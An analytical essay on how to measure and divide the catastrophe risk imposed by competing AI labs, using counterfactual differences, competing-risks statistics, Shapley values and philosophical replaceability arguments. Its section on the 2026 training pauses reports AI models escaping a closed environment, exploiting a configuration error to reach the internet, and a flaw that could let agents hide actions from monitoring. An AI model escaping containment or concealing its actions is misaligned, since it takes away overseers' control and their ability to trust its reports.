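Suppose two labs each build a system that goes fatally wrong with probability p, and that the two failures are independent, so that one tells us nothing about the other. People are safe only if both systems are, which has probability (1 − p)². The total risk is therefore

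1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

If one lab were absent, the total would be p. Subtracting this from the total with both labs gives a counterfactual difference of p − p², or p(1 − p), which is the probability that this lab's system fails and the other's doesn't. If both systems would fail, one fails first, and we can assume that each is equally likely to be first. Each lab's own-system probability is then half the total with both labs.

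| Chance that each system fails | Total risk | Each lab's counterfactual difference (points) | Each lab's own-system probability | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 9 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 37.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 49.5% | 81% |

Each lab's counterfactual difference is 9 points whether the two labs are fairly careful or very reckless. In the reckless case, each lab can correctly say that its absence would only reduce the risk from 99% to 90%. Neither lab's difference includes the 81% chance that both systems would fail, because removing one lab would still leave the other's system to fail.

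A lab's difference is the chance that its own system fails multiplied by the chance that every other system is safe. A lab can therefore reduce its difference without changing its own system, if its rivals' systems become more likely to fail. A lab with a 10% chance of failure adds 9 percentage points to the risk if its only rival also has a 10% chance, but 1 point if the rival has a 90% chance. The difference can't be negative here, as A's was in the race, because a safe system does nothing to stop the others from failing.

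The same arithmetic affects the incentive to be careful. If both labs have a 90% chance of failure and one cuts its own to 10%, the total falls from 99% to 91%. If the other then does the same, the total falls to 19%. The first lab's effort lowers the total by 8 points and the second's by 72, though both made the same cut. When both labs start at high risk, neither can lower the total much by acting alone, and a large reduction becomes possible only after one of them has acted.

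With n such labs, each one's counterfactual difference is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If ten labs each have a 10% chance, the total risk is 65%. Each lab's own-system probability is then 6.5%, but its counterfactual difference is 3.9 points. If each has a 1% chance, the total is 9.6% and the two figures nearly agree, at 0.96% and 0.91 points. The simple estimate that one developer out of ten adds a tenth of the risk is about right when the total is small. It overstates the difference when the total is large, as many of the people most worried about AI believe it is.

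### Three developers who are likely to get there anyway

An example from an online argument about AI policy shows how much the figures can differ. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 90% chance of being misaligned, meaning that its aims are dangerously different from what its makers wanted, in which case everyone dies. If it is aligned, it prevents any dangerous successors, as in the race between A, B and C.

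The chance that at least one developer gets there is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the total risk is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With two developers, these figures are 96% and 86.4%. Each developer's counterfactual difference is therefore 2.88 percentage points. As a check, one developer's presence matters only if both of the others would fall short, which has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2). In that case, it has a 72% chance of building the fatal system itself, and 72% of 4% is 2.88%.

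Each developer's own-system probability is a third of 89.28%, or 29.76%, more than ten times its difference. The total is thirty-one times the difference.

The figure of 2.88 points assumes that the other two developers are already there. A single developer with no rivals would create a risk of 72%, a second would add 14.4 points, and a third would add 2.88, for a total of 89.28%. Each of the three companies, taking the other two as given, correctly calculates that stopping would lower the risk by only 2.88 points. Those three reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three companies stopped, the risk would fall by 89.28 points.

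Treating 2.88 points as negligible would also be a mistake, since 2.88% of eight billion people is about 230 million expected deaths. Parfit gives the example of nuclear engineers, who may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million people.

Most of the overlap in this example exists because another developer would probably have built a powerful system if the first had not. How much that should excuse a company is a separate question.

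### When the systems share a flaw

Independence is a strong assumption, because AI companies use similar methods, train their systems on much the same text and hire one another's researchers. If the technique they all rely on for keeping AI under control doesn't work on very capable systems, it probably won't work for any of them.

In the extreme case, suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared technique is flawed, and that every system fails if it is and none fails otherwise. The total risk is 20% whether there are three labs, two or one, so each lab's counterfactual difference is zero. If each of the three labs is equally likely to be the first to fail, its own-system probability is a third of 20%, or 6.7%.

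Compare three labs that also have a 20% chance of failure each, but independently. The total risk is then 48.8%, it would be 36% with two labs, and each adds 12.8 points. For anyone inspecting a single lab, nothing distinguishes these two worlds, because its system has a one-in-five chance of failing in both. (Humanity is much better off in the first, where the failures coincide.)

Real systems would presumably have both shared and independent flaws. If there is a 20% chance of a shared failure, and otherwise each of three systems has an independent 10% chance of failing, the total risk is 41.7% and each lab adds 6.5 percentage points. The shared flaw makes up nearly half the total, but the amount each lab adds includes none of it.

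Whether Alder adds zero also depends on where the flaw came from. If Alder invented the technique, published it and persuaded everyone else to rely on it, the flaw might not exist without Alder, and Alder's difference could be as much as the full 20 points. If all the labs instead took the technique from the same university research, none of them is responsible in this way. So a company can claim that it adds nothing if it only copied the standard method, but not necessarily if it set the standard.

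### When another lab only brings the disaster forward

The figures so far don't account for when the catastrophe happens. In Parfit's example of poison and pre-emption, Y shortens the victim's life by a few minutes, which hardly matters. But an AI system that causes a catastrophe before another system would have might shorten everyone's life by several years.

Suppose each of three labs has a constant hazard of 10% a year, meaning that its system sets off a catastrophe at a rate of 0.1 a year as long as none has happened yet. The combined rate is 0.3 a year, so the chance of no catastrophe within t years is e^(−0.3t), and the expected wait for one is 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years. With two labs, the combined rate is 0.2 and the expected wait is 5 years. Adding one lab to the other two therefore shortens the expected wait by about 20 months.

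How much the third lab adds to the *probability* of catastrophe depends on the period we choose:

| Period | Total risk with three labs | Each lab's counterfactual difference (points) | Each lab's own-system probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25.9% | 7.8 | 8.6% |
| 4 years | 69.9% | 14.8 | 23.3% |
| 10 years | 95.0% | 8.6 | 31.7% |
| 30 years | 99.99% | 0.2 | 33.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0 | 33.3% |

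The counterfactual difference rises to almost 15 percentage points after about four years and then falls towards zero, because in the long run two labs are as sure to cause a catastrophe as three. The own-system probability keeps rising towards a third. A company that wanted to look harmless could report its difference over a century, while a critic could use the same hazards and the same measure but report it over four years.

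We could try to avoid this problem by describing the harm more exactly, so that a catastrophe in 2030 and a catastrophe in 2035 are different events. Philosophers have tried the same with Jones, who would not have died in quite the way he did if he had only been poisoned. Fumerton and Kress point out that a pedestrian whose gravity moved the bullet by a hair would then also be a cause of the death. But people care whether they die in 2030 or 2035, and not about a hair's difference in a bullet's path, so we can use the date without using every other detail.

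Biostatisticians have long dealt with this problem, because each person dies only once. They call causes *competing risks* when any one of them prevents the others. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked out what people would gain if smallpox disappeared. He measured the gain in years of life, because removing one cause of death doesn't change a person's chance of eventually dying. He found that life expectancy at birth would rise by about three years.

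Modern terminology distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate at which people who are still alive die of a given cause, such as cancer. The *cumulative incidence* is the probability of dying of cancer by a certain date when people also die of other causes. The third is how far deaths by that date would fall if cancer didn't exist. For a lab, these correspond respectively to its 10% a year, its own-system probability and its counterfactual difference.

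When fewer people die of heart disease, more live long enough to die of cancer, even if cancer has become no more dangerous. Similarly, if one of the three labs closes, each remaining lab's own-system probability over ten years rises from 31.7% to 43.2%, although neither has changed its system. Each lab's yearly hazard stays at 10%, which is a reason to use the hazard to describe a lab independently of its rivals.

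The value of the added time depends on what people do with it. The third lab's effect on the probability of catastrophe vanishes in the long run only if the hazards never end. Suppose that after ten years researchers learn how to make these systems safe, and the danger stops. Then the third lab has permanently raised the probability that humanity is destroyed by 8.6 points. If nobody ever learns how, the lab has brought that destruction forward by twenty months but has not made it more likely. We would judge the lab quite differently in these two cases, and which one applies depends on research that other people may do.

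Biostatisticians have shown that records of who died, when and of what aren't enough to determine whether the causes of death were independent, because nobody sees when a person who died of one cause would have died of another. Similarly, if we could watch the AI race many times over but recorded only which system failed first and when, we couldn't tell whether the labs' dangers were independent. We therefore couldn't work out from those records how much any one lab had added to the risk.

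## Does a developer impose less risk if a rival would have built the system anyway?

AI companies and their defenders often argue that if one company didn't build a dangerous system, another would. This argument concerns the counterfactual difference, and its strength depends on what the rival would do.

Suppose Alder is deciding whether to build a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Birch could build one too.

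| What Birch does | Total risk if Alder doesn't build | Total risk if Alder builds | Alder's counterfactual difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds | 0% | 10% | +10 |
| Builds an equally dangerous system whatever Alder does | 10% | 19% | +9 |
| Builds an equally dangerous system only if Alder doesn't | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Builds a system three times as dangerous only if Alder doesn't | 30% | 10% | −20 |

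Alder adds a system to the world if Birch would never build one, or would build one whatever Alder does. If Birch would build one only if Alder didn't, Alder's system replaces one that is at least as dangerous, so Alder's effect on the total risk is zero or negative. Alder's system has the same 10% chance of going wrong in every case.

"Someone else will build it anyway" is true in three of the four rows, including one where Alder adds nine percentage points. We can see rivals building AI, which is good evidence that they will build it regardless of what Alder does. But Alder makes no difference to the risk only if its system prevents a rival's from being built. In the race between labs A, B and C, this happened automatically because the winner stopped everyone else.

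A real company might have some chance d of keeping its rival out. If Birch is as careful as Alder and would otherwise certainly build, the total risk with Alder is 19% minus 9d percentage points, which is above the 10% risk from Birch alone unless d is 100%. If Birch is three times as dangerous, the total with Alder is 37% minus 27d points, compared with 30% from Birch alone. Alder then lowers the risk only if its chance of keeping Birch out is more than about 26%.

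Suppose Alder's system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If there is a 90% chance that its rival Birch would build an equally dangerous system in Alder's place, Alder adds one percentage point of risk. If Birch would definitely build the system but take two years longer, and safety research in those years would cut its danger from 10% to 7%, Alder adds three points by going first.

### The argument step by step

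The replacement argument, as a company might use it to deny that it does anything wrong, goes like this:

1. If Alder doesn't build its system, Birch will build one in its place.
2. Birch's system would be at least as dangerous.
3. So the total risk is no higher if Alder builds than if it doesn't.
4. The risk that a company imposes is the amount by which it raises the total.
5. So Alder imposes no risk.

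The premises about Birch are factual, and the third step follows from them. These steps are enough for someone who only wants to lower the total risk. A company that wants to show it respects a constraint against imposing risk also needs the claim about what "imposing" means. Carlsmith doesn't make that claim, since he accepts that Anthropic itself might cause human extinction.

Even if only the total risk matters, the third step may leave out an option. It compares building with just one alternative, in which Alder stays out and Birch carries on, but Alder might also be able to help bring about a rule that stops both.

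### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, and the strain of his wife having to work is damaging their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague replies that if George refuses the job, it will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with greater zeal.

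George would therefore be replacing a more dangerous rival. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, would say that he should obviously take the job. Williams disagrees. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the book with J. J. C. Smart from which the extract comes, he argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Utilitarians accept what he calls negative responsibility, the view that a person who knowingly lets a worse outcome happen is responsible for it. They would hold George responsible for the extra weapons research that the keener chemist would do if George refused. Williams objects that this lets other people's projects dictate George's decisions, because he would have to act against one of his deepest convictions when somebody else doesn't share it.

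Williams compares George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but denies that this is obvious.

He also denies that Jim would *make* the deaths happen by refusing. Pedro has intentions of his own, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative". The same applies to a company that says its competitors leave it no choice.

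It is harder to say why Jim may shoot but George should refuse. Williams suggests it might matter that the people at risk are real and in front of Jim, and he asks how far our objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed. The prisoners are also begging Jim to accept. The people at risk from an AI company are also real, but they haven't begged it to do anything, and it can't be nearly as sure what its rivals will do as Jim is of what Pedro will do.

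Williams's appeal to integrity explains why George may refuse, but it doesn't help much with counting risk. It wouldn't give a chemist who had always wanted to make nerve gas any reason to decline, nor would it give one to AI founders whose convictions favored building superintelligence. The people the founders endanger have the same complaint whether or not the founders feel uneasy about building it.

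### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist who thinks it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but joins in because someone else would otherwise do the work. Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. If the defence works, he says, it is hard to think of a terrible act it wouldn't excuse, since someone else will always take a job as a hired killer or a guard at a gas chamber.

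Glover nevertheless finds the argument hard to refute, because he thinks we should judge acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, he accepts that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, but he doubts that many acts are like that.

One reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks this doesn't help, because we have to describe the act fully before imagining that everyone does it. For the scientist, that means imagining that every qualified biologist takes a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise have taken, which would change nothing. If we leave out what other people would do, the test can lead to disaster. A country that ignored how others would react might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed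 because it was the only one that did.

Glover prefers to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can do something more useful instead. His refusal might slightly reduce the respectability of such research among colleagues who know him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he must deceive people every day. The deception may spread to the rest of his life, and he may lose his self-respect.

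These effects can be too small to matter. Glover imagines an unknown scientist with a large family and almost no chance of another job, and concedes that taking the weapons job might then be right. He contrasts ordinary people with someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal to go along with others could matter enormously. A leading AI company is much more like Russell than like the scientist. Governments, competitors and their employees would notice if it stopped because it thought the work too dangerous.

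Glover also discusses *spirals*, in which each person's choice influences the next. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. A small political party can gain votes because it has recently gained votes. If each new AI company makes the race look more inevitable to investors and engineers, a company that seems only to replace a rival may draw in others, and a departure could have the opposite effect. But Glover admits that nobody can say where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, so spirals are more a reason to doubt that a company makes no difference at all than a way to calculate the difference.

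Williams is suspicious of appeals to side effects because people demand much less evidence for a supposed remote effect when it supports the conventional answer. So someone who already wants AI companies to stop should be careful about assuming that one company's departure would inspire the others to stop too.

If the side effects favour taking the job, Glover thinks the scientist should take it. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that an honest person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to let them come through him. Glover objects that someone who follows this principle may avoid taking part in wrongdoing but leave other people worse off. He thinks we accept the principle partly because we admire the people who live by it, and admirable people can make bad decisions. So if Alder's refusal would leave the world with a more dangerous system, Glover might admire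 Alder's managers and still think they were wrong to refuse.

### MacAskill and the better replacement

William MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) bases a theory of career choice on the idea that Glover tries to limit. Suppose a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had her job would save nine. MacAskill concludes that she saves one life a week by taking the job.

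MacAskill applies the same subtraction to harm. Sophie, an altruistic graduate, could work as an engineer for a petrochemical company and give much of her salary to charity. The company harms people by adding to climate change, but if she declined the job, someone else would take it and emissions would be about the same. Taking the job would make nobody worse off and would help the people she donates to. MacAskill thinks well-informed victims of climate change would want her to accept, and he compares her to Jim.

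The comparison fails if her choice changes who is harmed. A wheat speculator may hurt different people than her replacement would have. MacAskill says her career may still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect. If she does less harm than her replacement, she is like someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much or more, she is like a bomber who destroys a munitions factory knowing that some civilians will die, and she needs to produce a much greater benefit to make up for the harm.

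Human extinction fits MacAskill's easier case, because the victims would be the same people whichever company's system killed them. If Alder displaces Birch and so lowers everyone's chance of dying, nobody can complain that they would have been safer without Alder. This seems to me the best argument for excusing a careful developer.

But a job at a petrochemical company goes to one person, whereas there is no fixed number of places for AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all build AI systems. They compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers, but if a newcomer takes some of these, the others can still build with what they have left.

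MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill says Schindler's choice was admirable partly because he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. An AI company can't easily copy him, because if it deliberately works badly, a reckless rival will overtake it. To displace that rival, it has to be good at building powerful systems and attract the customers and engineers the rival would have had.

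MacAskill excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and concentration camp guards, from his defence of jobs in which a person is replaceable. He thinks there are many reasons against them, including that a morally sensitive person probably couldn't do the work and that it would ruin her influence on others. He also says some strong reasons against these careers don't depend on consequences. But his first defence of Sophie, that nobody is worse off because of her, applies to a hit man whose target would have died anyway. He needs some other reason to exclude the hit man, and that reason might exclude AI companies too.

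Several replies concern the subtraction itself. Benjamin Todd's *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012) criticises the simple comparison between a person and her replacement, because replacing one person sets off a chain of replacements. If George takes the weapons job, the keener chemist may go to another weapons laboratory and displace someone else, or he may get a job making paint. We would have to follow the chain to its end to know what George had achieved. When Alder hires an engineer whom Birch wanted, Birch hires somebody else, and perhaps the only real change is that one more person leaves another industry for AI.

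80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill and Todd founded, later became more cautious about replaceability. Its *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) advises people to ask for a much more detailed analysis, like the one the charity had made for doctors, when someone argues from replaceability that they will have little impact. It also suggests that people who are unusually well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. A leading AI company that tells investors it has exceptional talent would therefore have difficulty also arguing that any competitor would have done the same.

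A post about harmful careers in finance on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's practical ethics blog points out that a donor can feel wholly responsible for the good she does with her money, but less responsible for the harm her job does because she shares that responsibility with others. A company makes the same mistake if it takes full credit for its safety research but counts only its marginal contribution to the danger.

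### A driver and a poisoner

Suppose a bus driver takes over a shift from a less careful colleague. His chance of causing a fatal crash during the shift is 1 in 10,000, and the colleague's would have been 3 in 10,000, so his counterfactual difference is −2 in 10,000. Now suppose a poisoner kills a man with a dose certain to be fatal, knowing that another poisoner would otherwise have given the man the same dose an hour later. Apart from that hour, the first poisoner's counterfactual difference is zero. Almost everybody would let the driver work and would send the poisoner to prison.

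Assuming a 1 in 10,000 risk is normal for a bus, the driver would be entitled to work even if his colleague were just as careful. His entitlement doesn't depend on lowering the risk, so the fact that he lowers it and the poisoner doesn't can't explain the difference between them.

The driver would need the replacement excuse if his own risk were much higher. Suppose he is drunk and has a 5% chance of killing someone, while his drunker colleague has a 15% chance. By driving, he lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, 500 times as much as the sober driver did. But he shouldn't drive if the bus can stay in the depot. If one of them had to drive, perhaps to evacuate people from a fire, it should be him. The replacement excuse seems to work only if someone has to drive.

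Intention is another possible explanation, since the poisoner means to kill and the driver doesn't. Intention matters, but the drunk driver wants only to finish his route, as Smith's man with the broken toaster wanted only to make toast.

We can also ask what the people at risk would choose. The passengers want a bus and would prefer the careful driver, while the poisoner's victim wants no poison at all. People exposed to AI risk would presumably prefer a careful developer to a reckless one, but many would prefer that neither built superintelligence yet. Preferring Alder to Birch doesn't mean they accept the risk from Alder, just as a victim who would rather have the kinder poisoner doesn't accept being poisoned.

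We can make the poisoner more like Jim. Suppose he uses a weaker dose that kills one time in three, and taking it protects the victim from the other poisoner's dose, which would certainly have killed him. The weaker dose then raises the victim's chance of survival from zero to two thirds. If the poisoner couldn't have warned the victim or stopped the other poisoner, I think he did the right thing. But if the victim dies of the weaker dose, the poisoner who gave it killed him. The other poisoner helps to justify the risk that the first one imposed, but it would be odd to say that the first one imposed none.

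This is a problem for the step in the replacement argument that equates imposing a risk with raising the total. Only a developer that imposes a risk has to justify it by showing that it had no safer option. This answers a possible reply that it makes no practical difference whether Alder imposes no risk or one it can justify. Courts hear related arguments from companies that say a competitor would have sold the harmful product if they hadn't.

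### When each company cites the other

Alder can justify building a system by saying that Birch would build it anyway, and Birch can say the same about Alder. Suppose only one of them will build it, and it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever built it. Each company's counterfactual difference is then zero. If both measure their contributions this way, neither counts any of the 20% risk that humanity faces.

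Alder and Birch each excuse building the system by saying the other would have built it anyway. Both excuses can be true only if each company would build even if the other dropped out, in which case neither is building only to replace the other. If either company would stop on seeing the other stop, the other's excuse is false.

Neither Alder nor Birch can see what the other would do. Each may honestly believe that the other would never stop, and both could be wrong for years, because neither finds out while both continue. Even if one did stop, the other might suspect that it was working in secret or would soon start again.

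A third, more dangerous company can give Alder and Birch a better excuse. Carlsmith rejects the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in which Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow, because some companies in the race, and some that might join it, seem to intend to "charge ahead regardless" of what others do. Suppose Cedar is such a company and its system has a 30% chance of causing disaster, compared with 10% each for Alder's and Birch's. If the first company to build its system stops the others from building theirs, and each is equally likely to be first, the total risk is 16.7%. Without Alder it would be 20%, and without both Alder and Birch it would be 30%. Alder and Birch can both truthfully say that the world is safer with them in the race than with Cedar alone.

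However, Alder and Birch are then relying on Cedar's recklessness and on their ability to stop it. They should also want a law or treaty that would stop Cedar, because that would lower the risk from 16.7% to zero if they stopped too. Carlsmith similarly says that Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people understand how to do it much more safely. If a company cites its rivals as a reason to build but lobbies against rules that would bind them, they are probably not its only reason.

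### The pauses of 2026

The premise that a rival would step in is a prediction, and in 2026 companies briefly tested something like it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its closed environment, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

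OpenAI stopped training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October.

Rivals kept releasing models during those 11 days. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google 2026, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). But companies take months to prepare such models, so both were almost certainly in development before OpenAI stopped.

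Rivals may also copy each other's restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a system.

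OpenAI says it used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. So the pause probably made OpenAI's own systems somewhat safer, whatever its rivals were doing.

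OpenAI's summer pause is very little evidence about whether rivals would replace a developer that left. OpenAI kept its staff, computers and customers, and everybody expected it to return, so investors had no reason to move their money to a competitor and competitors had no reason to change their plans. Anthropic also paused around the same time, which makes it hard to isolate a rival's reaction to either pause. We also don't know what the rivals would have released if nobody had paused.

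A fairer test would be a leading company stopping for good, or at least for as long as it takes to develop a new generation of models. We could then see whether its engineers joined rivals or left the industry, and whether the rivals moved their release dates up or eased off. Until that happens, much of the evidence will come from what rivals say they would do, and they have reasons to mislead. A company may try to look unstoppable so that its competitors give up, or try to avoid regulation by suggesting that it would stop by itself if things became dangerous.

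## Can a joint risk be divided into shares?

When Alder and Birch each excuse themselves by pointing to the other, neither counts any of the 20% risk that humanity faces. A rule for dividing the risk prevents this because the shares must add up to the total, so any part not assigned to one company must be assigned to another.

The simplest rule is to split the risk equally, which gives labs A, B and C 7.3% each. If A halved its chance of disaster, the total would fall from 22% to 20%, and B's and C's shares would fall by as much as A's.

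Another rule divides the risk in proportion to each lab's own-system probability. Some courts have similarly divided damages among manufacturers according to their sales. The labs' own-system probabilities already add up to the total risk, so the shares are the same 4%, 9% and 9%. The own-system probability is therefore one possible causal share.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide the gains from cooperation. When it is used to divide risk, each lab's share depends only on how large the total risk would be for every possible group of labs, not on whose system sets off the catastrophe.

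### How the Shapley value works

If the labs joined the race one at a time, each would change the total risk by an amount that depends on which labs had already joined. A lab's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders of joining.

Two labs, Alder and Birch, can join in only two orders. Suppose Alder's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, Birch's has a 30% chance, and the failures are independent. The risk is zero with neither lab, 10% with Alder alone, 30% with Birch alone, and 37% with both, since there is a 63% chance (0.9 × 0.7) that both systems are safe.

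- If Alder joins first, it adds 10 points, and Birch then adds 27 by raising the total from 10% to 37%.
- If Birch joins first, it adds 30 points, and Alder then adds 7.

Alder's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 7, which is 8.5 points. Birch's is the average of 27 and 30, which is 28.5. The two values add up to 37 points.

For n labs the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

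The sum covers every group S of labs that excludes lab i, s is the number of labs in S, and v(S) is what the total risk would be if only the labs in S existed. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which the labs in S, and no others, join before lab i.

The researcher Nuño Sempere made the best-known case for using this formula outside economics. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, wrote for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and admitted to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". He stresses that a few simple properties are enough to determine the formula:

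- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the total.
- *Symmetry*: labs that make the same difference to every group get the same share.
- *Linearity*: if the harm has two parts, such as expected deaths from accidents and from misuse, a lab's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.
- *Null player*: a lab that never changes the total, whichever group it joins, gets nothing.

Sempere calls the third property "order indifference" and expects it to be the most controversial. The null-player property does not follow from the other three, although he suggests that it does. An equal split has those three properties, yet it assigns a share to a lab that adds nothing. So anyone who prefers the Shapley value to an equal split needs to assume the null-player property separately.

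### A share below zero

For A, B and C, assume as before that some lab always wins and that the labs in any group keep their relative chances of being first. The risk is then 10% with A alone, 30% with B, C or both, 18.6% with A and one of the others, and 22% with all three. The table shows how many percentage points each lab adds in each of the six orders in which the labs can be added.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
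|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| B, A, C | −11.4 | 30 | 3.4 |
| B, C, A | −8 | 30 | 0 |
| C, A, B | −11.4 | 3.4 | 30 |
| C, B, A | −8 | 0 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3.1 | 12.6 | 12.6 |

Every row adds up to 22, and so do the averages. A's share is negative because A adds risk only when it joins first, and then it adds 10 points. In the other four orders, it joins a race that already has a 30% risk and lowers that risk by sometimes winning in place of a more dangerous lab. Those reductions outweigh the increases.

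B and C together therefore carry about 25 points, more than the whole risk. Suppose the three labs had to pay $22 billion into a compensation fund according to their shares. A would pay $4 billion if shares were based on own-system probability. If they were based on Shapley value, B and C would pay $12.6 billion each, and A would receive about $3 billion from the fund even though its system has a 4% chance of killing everyone.

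An economist might welcome this, because B and C would have an incentive to be as careful as A. The people A endangers might reply that it is strange to pay a company for being less dangerous than its rivals when it may still kill them.

Unlike an equal split, the Shapley value depends on why the other labs are careless. Suppose B and C each have a 50% chance of disaster if they win, so that the total risk is 34%. If their chance would be 50% with or without A, A's Shapley value is −9.6 points. If it would be 30% without A and rises to 50% only because A is in the race, A's Shapley value is +3.7 points. A's own-system probability is 4% in both cases.

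This method requires an estimate of the total risk for every possible group of labs. Three labs form seven possible groups, only one of which matches the actual world, and ten labs form 1,023. The counterfactual difference for one lab requires only two estimates.

### The first to fail in a random order

The Shapley value has a simple meaning when the labs' systems fail independently and any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose an inspector examines the systems one by one in a random order and stops at the first that would fail. A lab's Shapley value is the probability that the inspector stops at its system.

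A lab adds to the risk on joining only if its system would fail and every system already there is safe. The chance of this for Alder is 10% if it joins first and 7% if it joins after Birch (10% × the 70% chance that Birch's system is safe). The average over the two orders is 8.5%, which is the chance that Alder's system is the first failing one in a random order.

If n labs each have the same chance p of failing, each lab's Shapley value is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n, the total risk divided by the number of labs. For ten labs with a 10% chance each, this is 6.5%, the same as the own-system probability. The two measures agree whenever the systems that would fail are equally likely to fail in any order.

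A developer's Shapley value and its own-system probability differ if the order of release isn't random. Suppose Alder will always release its system a year before Birch, and that any fatal flaw takes effect at once. Alder's own-system probability is then 10% and Birch's is 27%, because Birch's system can destroy the world only if Alder's hasn't already. Their Shapley values are still 8.5% and 28.5%. The Shapley value therefore gives no weight to pre-emption, which matters a great deal when most people judge who killed whom.

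### Credit and decisions

Sempere recommends the Shapley value mainly because counterfactual differences give people bad incentives when they act together. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both give to P, withdrawing either gift would lose all 15 units, so each person has a counterfactual impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of 10. If both wanted the largest counterfactual impact, they would choose P, even though Q and R together would produce 20 units. Under the Shapley value, each would get 7.5 for P and 10 for Q or R, so they would choose Q and R.

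Counterfactual differences can also add up to too little. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so neither made a difference to whether it was invented. Under the Shapley value, each gets half the credit. Sempere applies the same rule to a harm from AI, in which ten people replicate and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and any one release is enough to cause all the damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, but each one's Shapley value is a tenth of the damage.

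Now suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to P. If Alice funds P as well, the world gets 15. If she funds Q instead, P never happens and the world gets 10. She would choose Q, the worse outcome, if she compared her share of P, 7.5, with her 10 for Q. A defender of the Shapley value can answer that Bob is no longer a party to the decision, and that with only one party left the Shapley value equals the counterfactual difference. But then Alice has to know whose decisions are still open before she can use the rule.

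The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for scenarios with cooperation and uses vaccine development as its example. Three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%, which adds up to 37.5% across the three teams. Funders who valued each team at 12.5% might reject all three. The Shapley value is 29.2% per team, an equal share of the 87.5%.

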